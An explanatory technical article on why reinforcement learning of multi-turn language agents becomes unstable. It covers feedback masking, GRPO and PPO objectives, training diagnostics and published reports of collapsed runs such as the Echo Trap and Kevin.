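# Why reinforcement learning of language agents becomes unstable over many turns

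## How a language agent is trained over several turns

A language agent is a large language model that works on a task by alternating between writing text and receiving results from other software, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a database. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the better attempts more probable. Researchers first applied this method to tasks where the model writes one response and receives one score. They have since extended it to exchanges of several turns. This has produced large gains in some cases, but many of these training runs collapse before they finish.

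In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to use a Python interpreter on competition mathematics. After 400 training steps, it reached 67 per cent accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The same base model, trained to reason in text alone, reached 40 per cent after 1,080 steps. Most public evidence about multi-turn training comes from open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so general claims about the practice are based on models of that size.

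The model being trained is usually called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on all the text so far.

### One problem, three turns

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) includes a problem from one of its own runs that illustrates the loop well. The problem gives the polynomial $f(x) = 2 + 0.3x + x^2 + 6x^4 - 5x^5 + x^6$ and asks for $f(-2)$ and the first intermediate value, $v_1$, using Horner's method, which evaluates a polynomial by repeated multiplication and addition.

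The prompt contains the question and an instruction to combine reasoning with programs. The model writes a few sentences and then a Python function. When the marker that ends a code block appears, the sampling software pauses the model, extracts the code, runs it in a sandbox and pastes the output into the text. Here the output is an error message because the function treated an integer as a list. Li and colleagues deliberately return such messages because they hypothesize that seeing the error helps the model write better code on the next try. They keep only the last line of each message, since full error reports fill the input with irrelevant file paths.

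The policy then continues from the longer text, generating a note that the function must store its results properly and a corrected version of the function. The interpreter runs this version and prints $v_1 = -7$. The policy's last response gives the answer, $f(-2) = 325.4$ and $v_1 = -7$. A checking program compares this with the reference answer and assigns a reward of 1, where a wrong answer would have received −1.

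A turn is one response by the model, together with the environment's reply if there is one. The Horner problem took three turns. Other tools need only small changes to the loop. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes a search query between two tags, and the software pastes the retrieved passages between two others. If a response contains neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a fixed sentence that prompts the policy to try again. The exchange ends when the policy answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

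### Who wrote which token

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, write the whole exchange, or trajectory, as

$$o = (q,\ l_0,\ f_0,\ l_1,\ f_1,\ \ldots,\ l_{K-1},\ f_{K-1})$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $l_k$ is the model's response in turn $k$, $f_k$ is the environment feedback that follows it, and $K$ is the number of turns. After a final answer there is no feedback, so the last $f$ is empty. For the Horner problem the pieces are these:

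| Piece | Content | Supplied by | Mask $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Question and instructions | Task data | 0 |
| $l_0$ | Reasoning and first function | Policy | 1 |
| $f_0$ | Error message | Interpreter | 0 |
| $l_1$ | Diagnosis and corrected function | Policy | 1 |
| $f_1$ | $v_1 = -7$ | Interpreter | 0 |
| $l_2$ | Final answer | Policy | 1 |

The distinction between the policy's tokens and the environment's follows from the mathematics of the method. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each token it wrote and the environment's probability of returning each piece of feedback. Training needs the derivative of the logarithm of this product with respect to the policy's parameters, $\theta$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. Only the terms for the policy's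 tokens remain, each weighted by the reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the steps in full.

### Feedback masking

The software stores a trajectory as one sequence of tokens, and a language model can compute a probability for any of them, including those that the interpreter printed. A careless implementation would therefore train the policy on text it didn't generate. Feedback masking prevents this by assigning each token a number $m$, 1 if the policy generated it and 0 otherwise, and multiplying the token's contribution to the loss by that number.

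According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, without the mask the policy would learn to predict the rows that the database returned, and so memorise the database's contents. The system leaves feedback tokens out of both the loss and the probability ratios used to compute it. Jin and colleagues also leave them out of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In an experiment in *Tool-Star* (2025), removing the mask made the reward fall quickly to −1 for a model of 3 billion parameters that used several tools. Earlier work with a single tool had not found this, and *Tool-Star* conjectures that feedback from several tools adds instability. One comparison on one small model is weak evidence for such a large effect, but the case for masking does not depend on it, because the derivation above already excludes the environment's tokens.

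The mask affects only the loss. Feedback stays in the model's input, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that it still influences every later prediction. In the Horner problem, training changes the probabilities of the tokens in $l_1$, which the policy produced with the error message in its input, but not the probability of the error message itself.

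### From rewards to advantages

Training uses a trajectory's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline. A reward of 1 means little by itself, because an agent earns it nearly every time on an easy question. Training makes the trajectory's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same question. The software samples a group of $G$ trajectories for one prompt, scores each, and computes

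$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose four trajectories receive the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. The successful trajectory has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Rewards of 1 and −1, as in *ToRL*, would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation remove the differences in offset and scale.

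Every token the policy wrote in a trajectory receives that trajectory's value, whichever turn the token belongs to. If the Horner trajectory were the only successful one of the four, the faulty function in $l_0$, the corrected function in $l_1$ and the answer in $l_2$ would all receive +1.73.

The size of an advantage depends on how rare the outcome was. In a group of four with three successes and one failure, each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. When all four trajectories earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient, as Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*. In practice, groups are usually larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, and Li and colleagues sampled 16.

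Some multi-turn systems compute the mean differently. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a variant that counts each reward once per turn before it normalises. If the success above took three turns and each failure took one, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages would be +1 for the success and −1 for each failure. Two systems that are both called GRPO can therefore weight the same four trajectories quite differently.

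### The clipped objective

With the mask and the advantage in place, the quantity that GRPO maximises is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big( \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t} m_{i,t}\, \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) \Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the trajectories sampled for them.
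- $G$ is the number of trajectories in a group, $i$ numbers the trajectories, and $t$ numbers the tokens within one.
- $m_{i,t}$ is the mask, and $n_i$ is its sum over trajectory $i$, which equals the number of tokens that the policy wrote there.
- $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio: the token's probability under the current policy $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that sampled it.
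- $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ by $1-\varepsilon$ and one above $1+\varepsilon$ by $1+\varepsilon$. The constant $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

The clipping comes from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and its effect depends on the sign of the advantage. If a token had probability 0.20 when the policy sampled it and later updates raise this to 0.26, the ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of +1.73, the unclipped product is 2.25 and the clipped product is 2.08. The objective uses the smaller, clipped product, which stays constant if the ratio rises further, so this token no longer contributes to the gradient.

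If the same token instead has an advantage of −0.58, the unclipped product is −0.75 and the clipped product is −0.70. The minimum is the unclipped product, so the gradient keeps pushing the token's probability back down. When the advantage is negative, clipping takes effect only once the ratio has fallen below 0.8, so it doesn't limit how far the ratio can rise above 1.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, while the same objective without any restraint scored −0.39. The experiment explains why language-model developers adopted clipping, but its policies were networks with only two layers of 64 units, so it is weak evidence of how well clipping restrains a model a million times larger.

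Systems also differ in how they average over tokens. The formula above averages within each trajectory first, so a token in a trajectory of 2,000 policy tokens counts half as much as one in a trajectory of 1,000. Deng and colleagues pool all the tokens in the group and weight them equally, which gives long trajectories more influence.

### PPO and its second network

GRPO kept PPO's ratio and clipping but changed the source of the advantage. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come. If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after a token, that token looks like a good choice and is credited with +0.3. Generalised advantage estimation adds up these changes from the current token onward, with a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how quickly their weights shrink. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate change counts, while at $\lambda = 1$,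 with no discount for delay, the result is the final reward minus the critic's current estimate.

PPO can give tokens in one trajectory different advantages, which GRPO in its basic form cannot. But PPO also needs a critic about as large as the policy, and the critic's estimates may be wrong. Feng and colleagues used PPO, Li and colleagues used GRPO, and Jin and colleagues tried both. In *Agentic RL*, a survey of current practice, Wolfe finds that GRPO is the most common choice but notes some movement back to PPO for long tasks. The developers of GLM-5.2 switched from GRPO to PPO because their software splits very long trajectories into several pieces. Attempts at the same prompt then produce different numbers of pieces, which makes comparison within a group awkward.

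### On-policy and off-policy updates

Training alternates between sampling trajectories and updating the policy. In on-policy training, which *DeepSeekMath* used, the software samples a batch, makes one update and discards the batch, so the data always comes from the policy being updated. In theory, every importance ratio is then exactly 1 at the moment of the update, and clipping has no effect.

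Sampling takes a lot of compute, so most systems use each batch for several updates. Xue and colleagues sampled batches of 512 and updated on 128 at a time, for four updates per batch. Only the first update is strictly on-policy. By the fourth, the policy has changed three times since it produced the data, so the training is mildly off-policy. The importance ratio is meant to correct for this difference.

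Tool use adds another delay, since one trajectory may wait minutes for a slow tool while others finish. Wolfe reports that developers therefore train most agents asynchronously, with sampling and updating on separate hardware. A long trajectory may then begin under one version of the policy and reach the optimiser several versions later.

### The curves an engineer watches

During a run, the engineer follows a handful of numbers, plotted against the training step.

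The most obvious measure of training progress is the average reward. It tracks the policy's score on its training tasks, which can rise without the policy getting better at them. In the practitioner's manual *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The usual safeguard is a separate test on held-out problems.

The gradient norm is the size of the proposed change to the model's parameters in one update. It is the length of the vector of derivatives, or the square root of the sum of their squares. It stays within a narrow range in a steady run, and a spike means that one batch has produced an unusually large gradient.

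Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities for the next token are:

$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A policy that is certain of the next token has entropy 0. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33. Very low entropy means that repeated attempts at a question come out nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Very high entropy means that the policy is choosing almost at random.

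KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities for the same next token, and is zero only when they agree. Engineers most often track it between the current policy and the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it from sampled tokens alone as $u - \ln u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. If a token's probability has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, $u$ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* penalised this divergence with a weight of $\beta = 0.04$. Feng and colleagues set the weight to zero, and Li and colleagues dropped the term to encourage exploration, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point in their runs.

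Verma's checklist also includes response length, the spread of rewards and the largest importance ratio in a batch. The average ratio can look normal even when a few tokens have ratios far from 1.

### What extra turns change

The formula for GRPO is the same for one turn as for ten, apart from the mask, but the data that goes into it differs.

The input grows with every turn because each one adds both a response and its feedback. *DeepSeekMath* capped its single responses at 1,024 tokens. Xue and colleagues began with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and five turns, and later raised it to 24,000 tokens and ten turns. Training steps also take longer. On eight GPUs, Li and colleagues measured 118 seconds per step without tools, 237 with one tool call allowed and 288 with two.

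More of the text also comes from outside the model. In single-turn training, the policy writes everything after the prompt, and each new input is the old one plus the token just chosen. Tools break this pattern because their output may vary from one call to the next, and may depend on files or database entries that earlier actions changed and that the model cannot see. Developers give each trajectory its own copy of the environment, usually in a container, so that parallel attempts do not interfere with one another. Trajectories that share a prompt can still soon have quite different inputs. For example, if an attempt at the Horner problem had correct code in the first turn, the error message would never appear in its input.

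Finally, the reward arrives later. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the last token of the last response receives the reward and every earlier token receives zero, so even ten turns provide only one number to learn from. Li and colleagues tried to provide an earlier signal by subtracting 0.5 for code that would not run, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the penalty favoured programs so simple that they ran without errors but could not solve the problem.

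## Reports of training runs that broke down

A training run has collapsed when its reward or its share of valid outputs falls and does not recover by itself. Developers of language agents have described such runs since at least April 2025. Their accounts range from controlled comparisons to passing remarks in blog posts.

### One turn compared with several

Xue and colleagues tested whether extra turns make training less stable. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. In one run, the model wrote a single response to each mathematics problem, with reasoning and an optional block of Python. In the other, it could read the interpreter's output and continue. By default, they used GRPO, allowed five turns and sampled 16 trajectories per problem.

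The single-turn run improved smoothly, but in the multi-turn run the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed. Plain multi-turn training scored at most 20.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME within 1,000 gradient steps. Reinforcement learning on text alone brought the same base model to 22.1 per cent, so access to an interpreter gave no benefit.

Training over several turns does not have to break down. Xue and colleagues also tried excluding from each update all trajectories with a void turn, meaning a turn that contains neither a complete tool call nor a final answer. The same model then reached 50.5 per cent, and its gradient norm showed almost no spikes.

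The comparison is good evidence that something about extra turns caused the trouble, but it doesn't isolate what. Extra turns bring longer inputs, text from the interpreter and more chances to fail before the reward arrives, and the experiment changes all of these at once. The paper also doesn't report the step at which the trouble began or how many times the runs were repeated. Repeats matter because *T²PO* (2026) shows that leading methods for multi-turn training are unstable across random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. A single pair of curves could therefore overstate or understate the effect of extra turns.

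In a blog post two months before the paper, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote that multi-turn training from base models failed consistently, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. The post reports that entropy collapsed, response lengths were irregular, and the share of responses containing code was unstable. But the paper emphasises that the model's text became more random, which would normally mean higher entropy. Entropy could have been low at one stage of a run and high at another, or it could have been low for most tokens and high for a few.

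### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) named one pattern of collapse and looked for its early signs. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on three small games. In Bandit, the model chooses between two options with random payouts, labelled with professions such as teacher and engineer. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes around a grid, and some wrong pushes can't be undone. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a grid where the result of each move is partly random. A larger version with 3 billion parameters learned to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Trajectories had at most five turns and ten actions, and each run lasted 100 to 200 rounds of sampling and updating.

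On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO, although the collapse came later with PPO and its scores were higher. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO, probably because chance events made it hard for PPO's critic to estimate future reward. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's existing knowledge of shopping was enough to earn high rewards from the start.

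Early in the Bandit runs, the model reasoned in varied ways about what each profession might imply for the payout. Later, it repeated fixed phrases and made the same choice every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a few phrasings that earned reward, so the model samples them more often and the alternatives less often.

The first sign was usually a fall in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same starting position:

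| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Spikes at step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest at about step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Spikes at step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Spikes at step 110 |

The reward figures come from PPO runs, but Wang and colleagues list the gradient spikes only by task, so some of the spikes may come from GRPO runs. As far as the two can be compared, no spike came before the average reward had stopped rising. They describe the spikes as the point after which recovery becomes unlikely. The timing fits that description better than the idea that large gradients started the decline.

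Entropy was a less consistent sign of collapse. RAGEN includes a drop in entropy in its definition of the Echo Trap, as one would expect from a policy that repeats itself. But it also associates collapse with rapid rises or erratic changes in entropy, and gives the GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban as examples.

Wang and colleagues present the Echo Trap as an instability that multi-turn training introduces, but training on Bandit, a single-turn task, also collapsed in their experiments. The trap may be more common or more severe over several turns, but they include no single-turn version of Sokoban or Frozen Lake for comparison.

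The remedy, StarPO-S, mainly filters the training data. It computes the standard deviation of the rewards across the sampled attempts from each starting position, then trains only on the positions with the highest values, where the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. StarPO-S also uses a critic, removes the KL penalty, and raises the upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of a successful token grow further in one update.

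They tested the filter separately by varying how much data it kept. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most variable 75 per cent extended stable training from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50 per cent prevented collapse for the whole run. GRPO benefited only modestly. They chose to keep 25 per cent by default but warn that such heavy filtering may not suit every task. The choice of data therefore affects when a run collapses, at least for a very small model on a simple game.

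### Search agents under GRPO and PPO

The common view that GRPO is less stable than PPO comes mainly from work on search agents. Jin and colleagues trained one such agent, Search-R1, with both algorithms, using Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. According to Deng and colleagues, the reward under GRPO collapsed abruptly when training started from a base model, while PPO was steadier under comparable settings. They report the same abrupt collapse in *SimpleTIR* and in another search agent, ZeroSearch. They also observed that the reward often declined for some time before the final collapse. This suggests a fault that builds up over time, since a single unlucky batch would not cause an earlier decline.

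In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Search-R1 with the same data, search system and method of generating trajectories. They compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, on the 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO was again the least stable, but its average accuracy over seven question-answering tests was 43.3 per cent, between REINFORCE at 43.7 and PPO at 42.2. The tested version presumably came from before any collapse, because a collapsed policy would score far lower, so final scores can fail to show that a run was unstable.

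Xu and colleagues also made PPO collapse in two ways. In one, they used the original Search-R1 prompt, which instructs the model to reason between a pair of tags every time it receives new information. One PPO run with this prompt collapsed as the number of reasoning tags surged. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags had a correlation of 0.43 with the reward, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues infer that the policy had learned to add tags because they happened to accompany success. Ten steps are a small sample for that conclusion, but a prompt that asked directly for a search or an answer did make training more stable and raised accuracy from 40.3 to 42.2 per cent.

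The other collapse happened after Xu and colleagues changed the reward in Search-R1. The method normally gives 1 for an answer that matches the reference exactly and 0 for anything else, but they used the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The total score then fell sharply in some phases of training because the model had largely stopped answering. The accuracy of the answers it did give stayed roughly constant.

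They attribute this to missing and wrong answers both earning zero. That explains why silence wasn't discouraged, but not fully why training drifted towards it, since a correct answer would still earn more. To fix the collapse, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if a trajectory contained no search and another 0.1 if it contained no answer. The collapse disappeared, and exact-match accuracy rose from 39.1 to 42.9 per cent.

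Other evidence weakens the general claim about GRPO. In *R-Search* (2025), GRPO learned faster than PPO and reached a higher reward on Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes. This may be because those models were instruction-tuned, whereas Deng and colleagues were describing base models. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), concludes that GRPO needs fewer updates, that PPO tends to be more stable when rewards are noisy and delayed, and that the two often reach comparable final rewards.

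### Nonsense that began in the last turn

Cognition, a company that develops coding agents, encountered a slower breakdown in a model called Kevin. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The model had four turns to write a kernel, read the test results and improve the kernel. They used GRPO with 16 trajectories per task and no KL penalty. The reward for each turn combined the score of its kernel with smaller shares of the scores from later turns.

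With longer training, QwQ-32B began to produce repetitive and nonsensical text, first in the last turn and then in earlier turns, before it collapsed. An early warning sign was a change in how the model opened its reasoning. It had always started with the word "Okay" and a comma, but later in training it began to write variants such as "Okay Amigos". The share of unusual openings started to rise around step 48, and the nonsensical text appeared 15 steps later.

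An earlier report on Kevin, which Xue and colleagues quote, puts the first nonsense at steps 35 to 40. The two figures may come from different runs. They may also be counted in different units, because each training step in Kevin contains two gradient updates.

Baronio and colleagues first added a KL penalty, which slowed learning without improving stability. They then limited the gradient norm to 0.05 and divided the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length. These changes delayed the nonsense until step 100, but because the researchers made both at once, it is unclear which one helped. They stopped training the final model at step 40. They suspect that QwQ-32B was easy to destabilise because it had already been trained heavily after pretraining.

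Kevin also compares single-turn with multi-turn training. The single-turn reward levelled off while the multi-turn reward rose steadily, which shows that extra turns helped the model learn. This need not contradict the comparison by Xue and colleagues, because Baronio and colleagues ended the single-turn run at step 50, before the point where their warning sign predicts nonsense in multi-turn training. The run was therefore too short to show whether single-turn training would have remained stable for longer.

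Several other cases from 2025 are known mainly through brief mentions. In their blog post, Xue and colleagues say that the developers of ZeroTIR, which trains base models to solve mathematics problems with Python, and of Kimi-Researcher, a research agent from Moonshot AI, met similar problems, but they give no steps or curves for either. Their later paper lists a ZeroTIR model with 7 billion parameters at 39.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, so any instability in its training did not prevent a useful result. It also lists a model from *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, by Bai and colleagues, at 42.3 per cent. That model started from a mathematics-specialised version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Xue and colleagues cite it as a training recipe, not as an example of collapse.

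### Reports from 2026

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found repeated surges in entropy when they trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Entropy fell at first, as the models learned the correct format for actions, then rose sharply and subsided in cycles that continued through training. The reward often stalled or dropped during a rise. Responses repeated more sentences, and in WebShop the models more often selected product features that were not on the page.

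Some of this damage remained after the rise that caused it had ended. An agent can repeat sentences and still make the correct purchase, and the reward then reinforces the repetition along with the rest of the trajectory. Li and colleagues contrast the cycles they observed with single-turn training, where entropy usually falls and stays low. However, they take the single-turn pattern from earlier studies of mathematics and did not run a matched single-turn experiment.

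Li and colleagues give final results for 16 runs of GRPO and a related algorithm, GiGPO, without any added remedy. Fifteen ended with success rates between 63 and 92 per cent. The other, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained on WebShop with GRPO, ended at zero. Li and colleagues attribute the cycles to correct and incorrect trajectories that look too similar inside the model, and their remedy trains the model to separate the two. With the remedy, the Llama model reached 80 per cent. It also reached 75 per cent without the remedy when trained with GiGPO instead of GRPO, so the improvement by itself is weak evidence for their explanation.

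The gradient was most unstable in *Dr. MAS* (2026), which trained three cooperating agents, each with its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B, on a multi-turn search task. Under ordinary GRPO, the search agent's gradient norm quickly passed 80 and then became NaN ("not a number"), the value software returns when a calculation has no valid result. A modified algorithm kept the norms low on the same task. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026) describes a separate failure, in which training makes the tokens that control tool calls far too likely.

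Laboratories that train large agents have published much less detail. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a later coding model from Cognition in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. Its trajectories often need tens or hundreds of turns. They write that they have refined their algorithm for stability since Kevin and that performance keeps improving with more steps. They also report side effects, including excessive checking and reasoning that goes in loops, which would not appear as a collapse on a reward curve.

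ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a talk by Cognition's head of research, but it gets the names of the models wrong, so its details need some caution. According to the summary, runs trained successfully for perhaps 200 steps and then collapsed. The team looked for the cause, changed the algorithm and started again. Each new run followed almost the same path up to the old point of collapse and then continued beyond it. If the summary is accurate, these collapses had repeatable causes and owed little to chance. For the next model, SWE-1.7, the main obstacle was that entropy fell so low that the policy stopped exploring and its improvement levelled off.

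### Different events under one name

The table below compares the reports that describe the course of a breakdown. "Unclear" means that the published description does not settle the point.

| Run | Course of the breakdown | Entropy | Gradient norm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, mathematics, GRPO | Performance collapses; step unclear | Accounts differ | Repeated spikes; order unclear | Single-turn run |
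| Wang and colleagues, Frozen Lake, PPO | Gradual warning from step 40, collapse at step 90 | Falls in the general pattern | Spikes as the reward collapses | Different amounts of filtering |
| Wang and colleagues, Bandit, PPO | Gradual warning from about step 70, reward peaks at step 120 | Falls in the general pattern | Spikes 50 steps after the peak | GRPO run |
| Deng and colleagues, on search agents, GRPO | Decline, then sudden collapse | Unclear | Unclear | PPO runs |
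| Xu and colleagues, search, PPO with F1 reward | Sharp drops as answers disappear | Unclear | Unclear | Same reward with penalties |
| Baronio and colleagues, GPU programs, GRPO | Gradual, from the last turn backwards | Unclear | Tighter limit may have delayed it | Runs with other settings |
| Li and colleagues, household tasks and shopping | Repeated setbacks, usually with recovery | Rises and falls in cycles | Unclear | Runs with an added loss |
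| *Dr. MAS*, search, GRPO | Sudden | Unclear | Passes 80, then becomes invalid | Modified algorithm |

These reports describe different kinds of events. A policy in the Echo Trap still writes fluent text, but the text has lost its variety. Kevin's late outputs were incoherent. The search agent that stopped answering had kept most of its ability to answer correctly, and a small change to the reward restored its performance. In *Dr. MAS*, the calculation itself failed. The cycles that Li and colleagues found do not usually count as collapse, because the runs recovered.

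A remedy for one of these problems may be useless or harmful for another. Rewarding higher entropy might help a policy that repeats itself, but it would make a policy that already writes nonsense worse. Limiting the gradient norm cannot prevent a decline that began 50 steps before the first spike, although it might make the decline less severe.

Some reported collapses may also have mundane causes. Verma lists a bug in QwQ-32B's standard chat template, the text format that marks who is speaking. The bug makes the model's input differ between sampling and training. Kevin started from QwQ-32B, so the bug may have contributed to its collapse, though this is speculation. Verma also cites a case where badly calibrated rewards for individual turns made a tool-using agent worse by up to 14 percentage points. On a graph, such errors could look much like a fundamental limit of the algorithm.

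The evidence for particular causes is strongest where researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Xue and colleagues did this for the number of turns, Wang and colleagues for the amount of filtered data, and Xu and colleagues for the prompt, the reward and the algorithm. The Kevin paper carefully describes a breakdown in its multi-turn runs but includes no single-turn run of equal length. The mentions of ZeroTIR and Kimi-Researcher and the summary of Cognition's talk are anecdotes. They make it more plausible that the problem is widespread but do little to explain it.

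The published cases also cannot show how often multi-turn training collapses, because developers have more reason to write about a dramatic failure than an uneventful run. Many runs succeed. In *TIER* (2026), GRPO trained Qwen3-8B for 500 steps to combine several tools. The reward stayed at about 0.72 to 0.75 between steps 100 and 350, then climbed towards 0.9. An engineer who stopped the run at step 350 might have thought it had failed. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score from 11 to 39 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Microsoft AI (2026) also reports steady gains over long reinforcement learning runs for MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, but that result is not specifically about multi-turn training.

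## How environment feedback makes the agent's next words less predictable

When Xue and colleagues compared single-turn with multi-turn training, the extra turns changed several things at once, including that the model began to read tool output, which it had not written. They argue that the instability starts there, because tool output differs from the text the model learned from and so makes the model less certain how to continue. In their account, the model then picks unlikely words more often and has to continue from those words too.

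### From an error message to an unlikely sentence

During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text from web pages, books and programs. At most positions it gives high probability to a few tokens and very little to the rest. In a single-turn task, most of the input after the prompt therefore consists of tokens to which the model assigned fairly high probability.

Tool feedback can be much less likely under the policy than the text the policy generates. In the Horner problem, the policy would rarely have written the error message itself at that point, because its preceding text presents the function as a working solution.

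The model's next response continues from the environment's feedback. If the model has seen little text like that feedback, its probabilities spread over more tokens, and random sampling picks unlikely tokens more often. Even a small increase in their frequency matters because responses are long. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of derailing the sentence, a 200-token response has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such token. If the chance per token rises to 1 per cent, the chance for the whole response rises to 87 per cent.

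In the next turn, the input contains the strange feedback and the model's own strange words, and the distribution may flatten further. According to Xue and colleagues, the process often ends in a void turn, in which the model may write a fragment of code, repeat itself, or stop early because it happened to sample the token that ends a response. They separately connect unlikely tokens to large gradients.

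*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) had given a similar explanation a few months earlier, that feedback interrupts the model's reasoning and that these interruptions accumulate as the model uses tools more often.

### What masking leaves in place

Feedback masking does not prevent any of this, because it leaves the feedback in the model's input. For the response in turn $k$, training adjusts

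$$\ln \pi_\theta(l_k \mid q,\ l_0,\ f_0,\ \ldots,\ l_{k-1},\ f_{k-1})$$

Every earlier piece of feedback stands to the right of the vertical bar, where it affects the probability of each token in $l_k$.

Verma recommends building the mask piece by piece as the trajectory grows, then checking in code that the mask matches the trajectory's length and includes at least some policy tokens. These checks catch coding errors, but they do not make the feedback more familiar to the model.

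Even when a mask excludes feedback from the loss, the model can still learn to respond confidently to error messages without learning to predict them. When training raises the probability of the corrected function in $l_1$, it also changes how the model processes the error message before it.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) also trains the agent to predict the next piece of feedback, using a separate loss. Feedback contains IDs, product names and random strings, which the model cannot learn to predict. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token that appears. Its slope has magnitude $1/p$, so it pushes hardest on these unpredictable tokens. For a token with probability 0.001, the magnitude is 1,000. The paper instead uses $1 - p$, whose slope has magnitude 1 at every probability, and stops training on a token once the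 model predicts it with enough confidence.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) includes terminal output in the loss during supervised fine-tuning, before GRPO begins, whereas Verma advises masking it during fine-tuning too. This approach also indirectly tests the claim by Xue and colleagues. If unfamiliar feedback is the main reason for uncertain responses, a model that has learned to predict terminal output should write with lower entropy.

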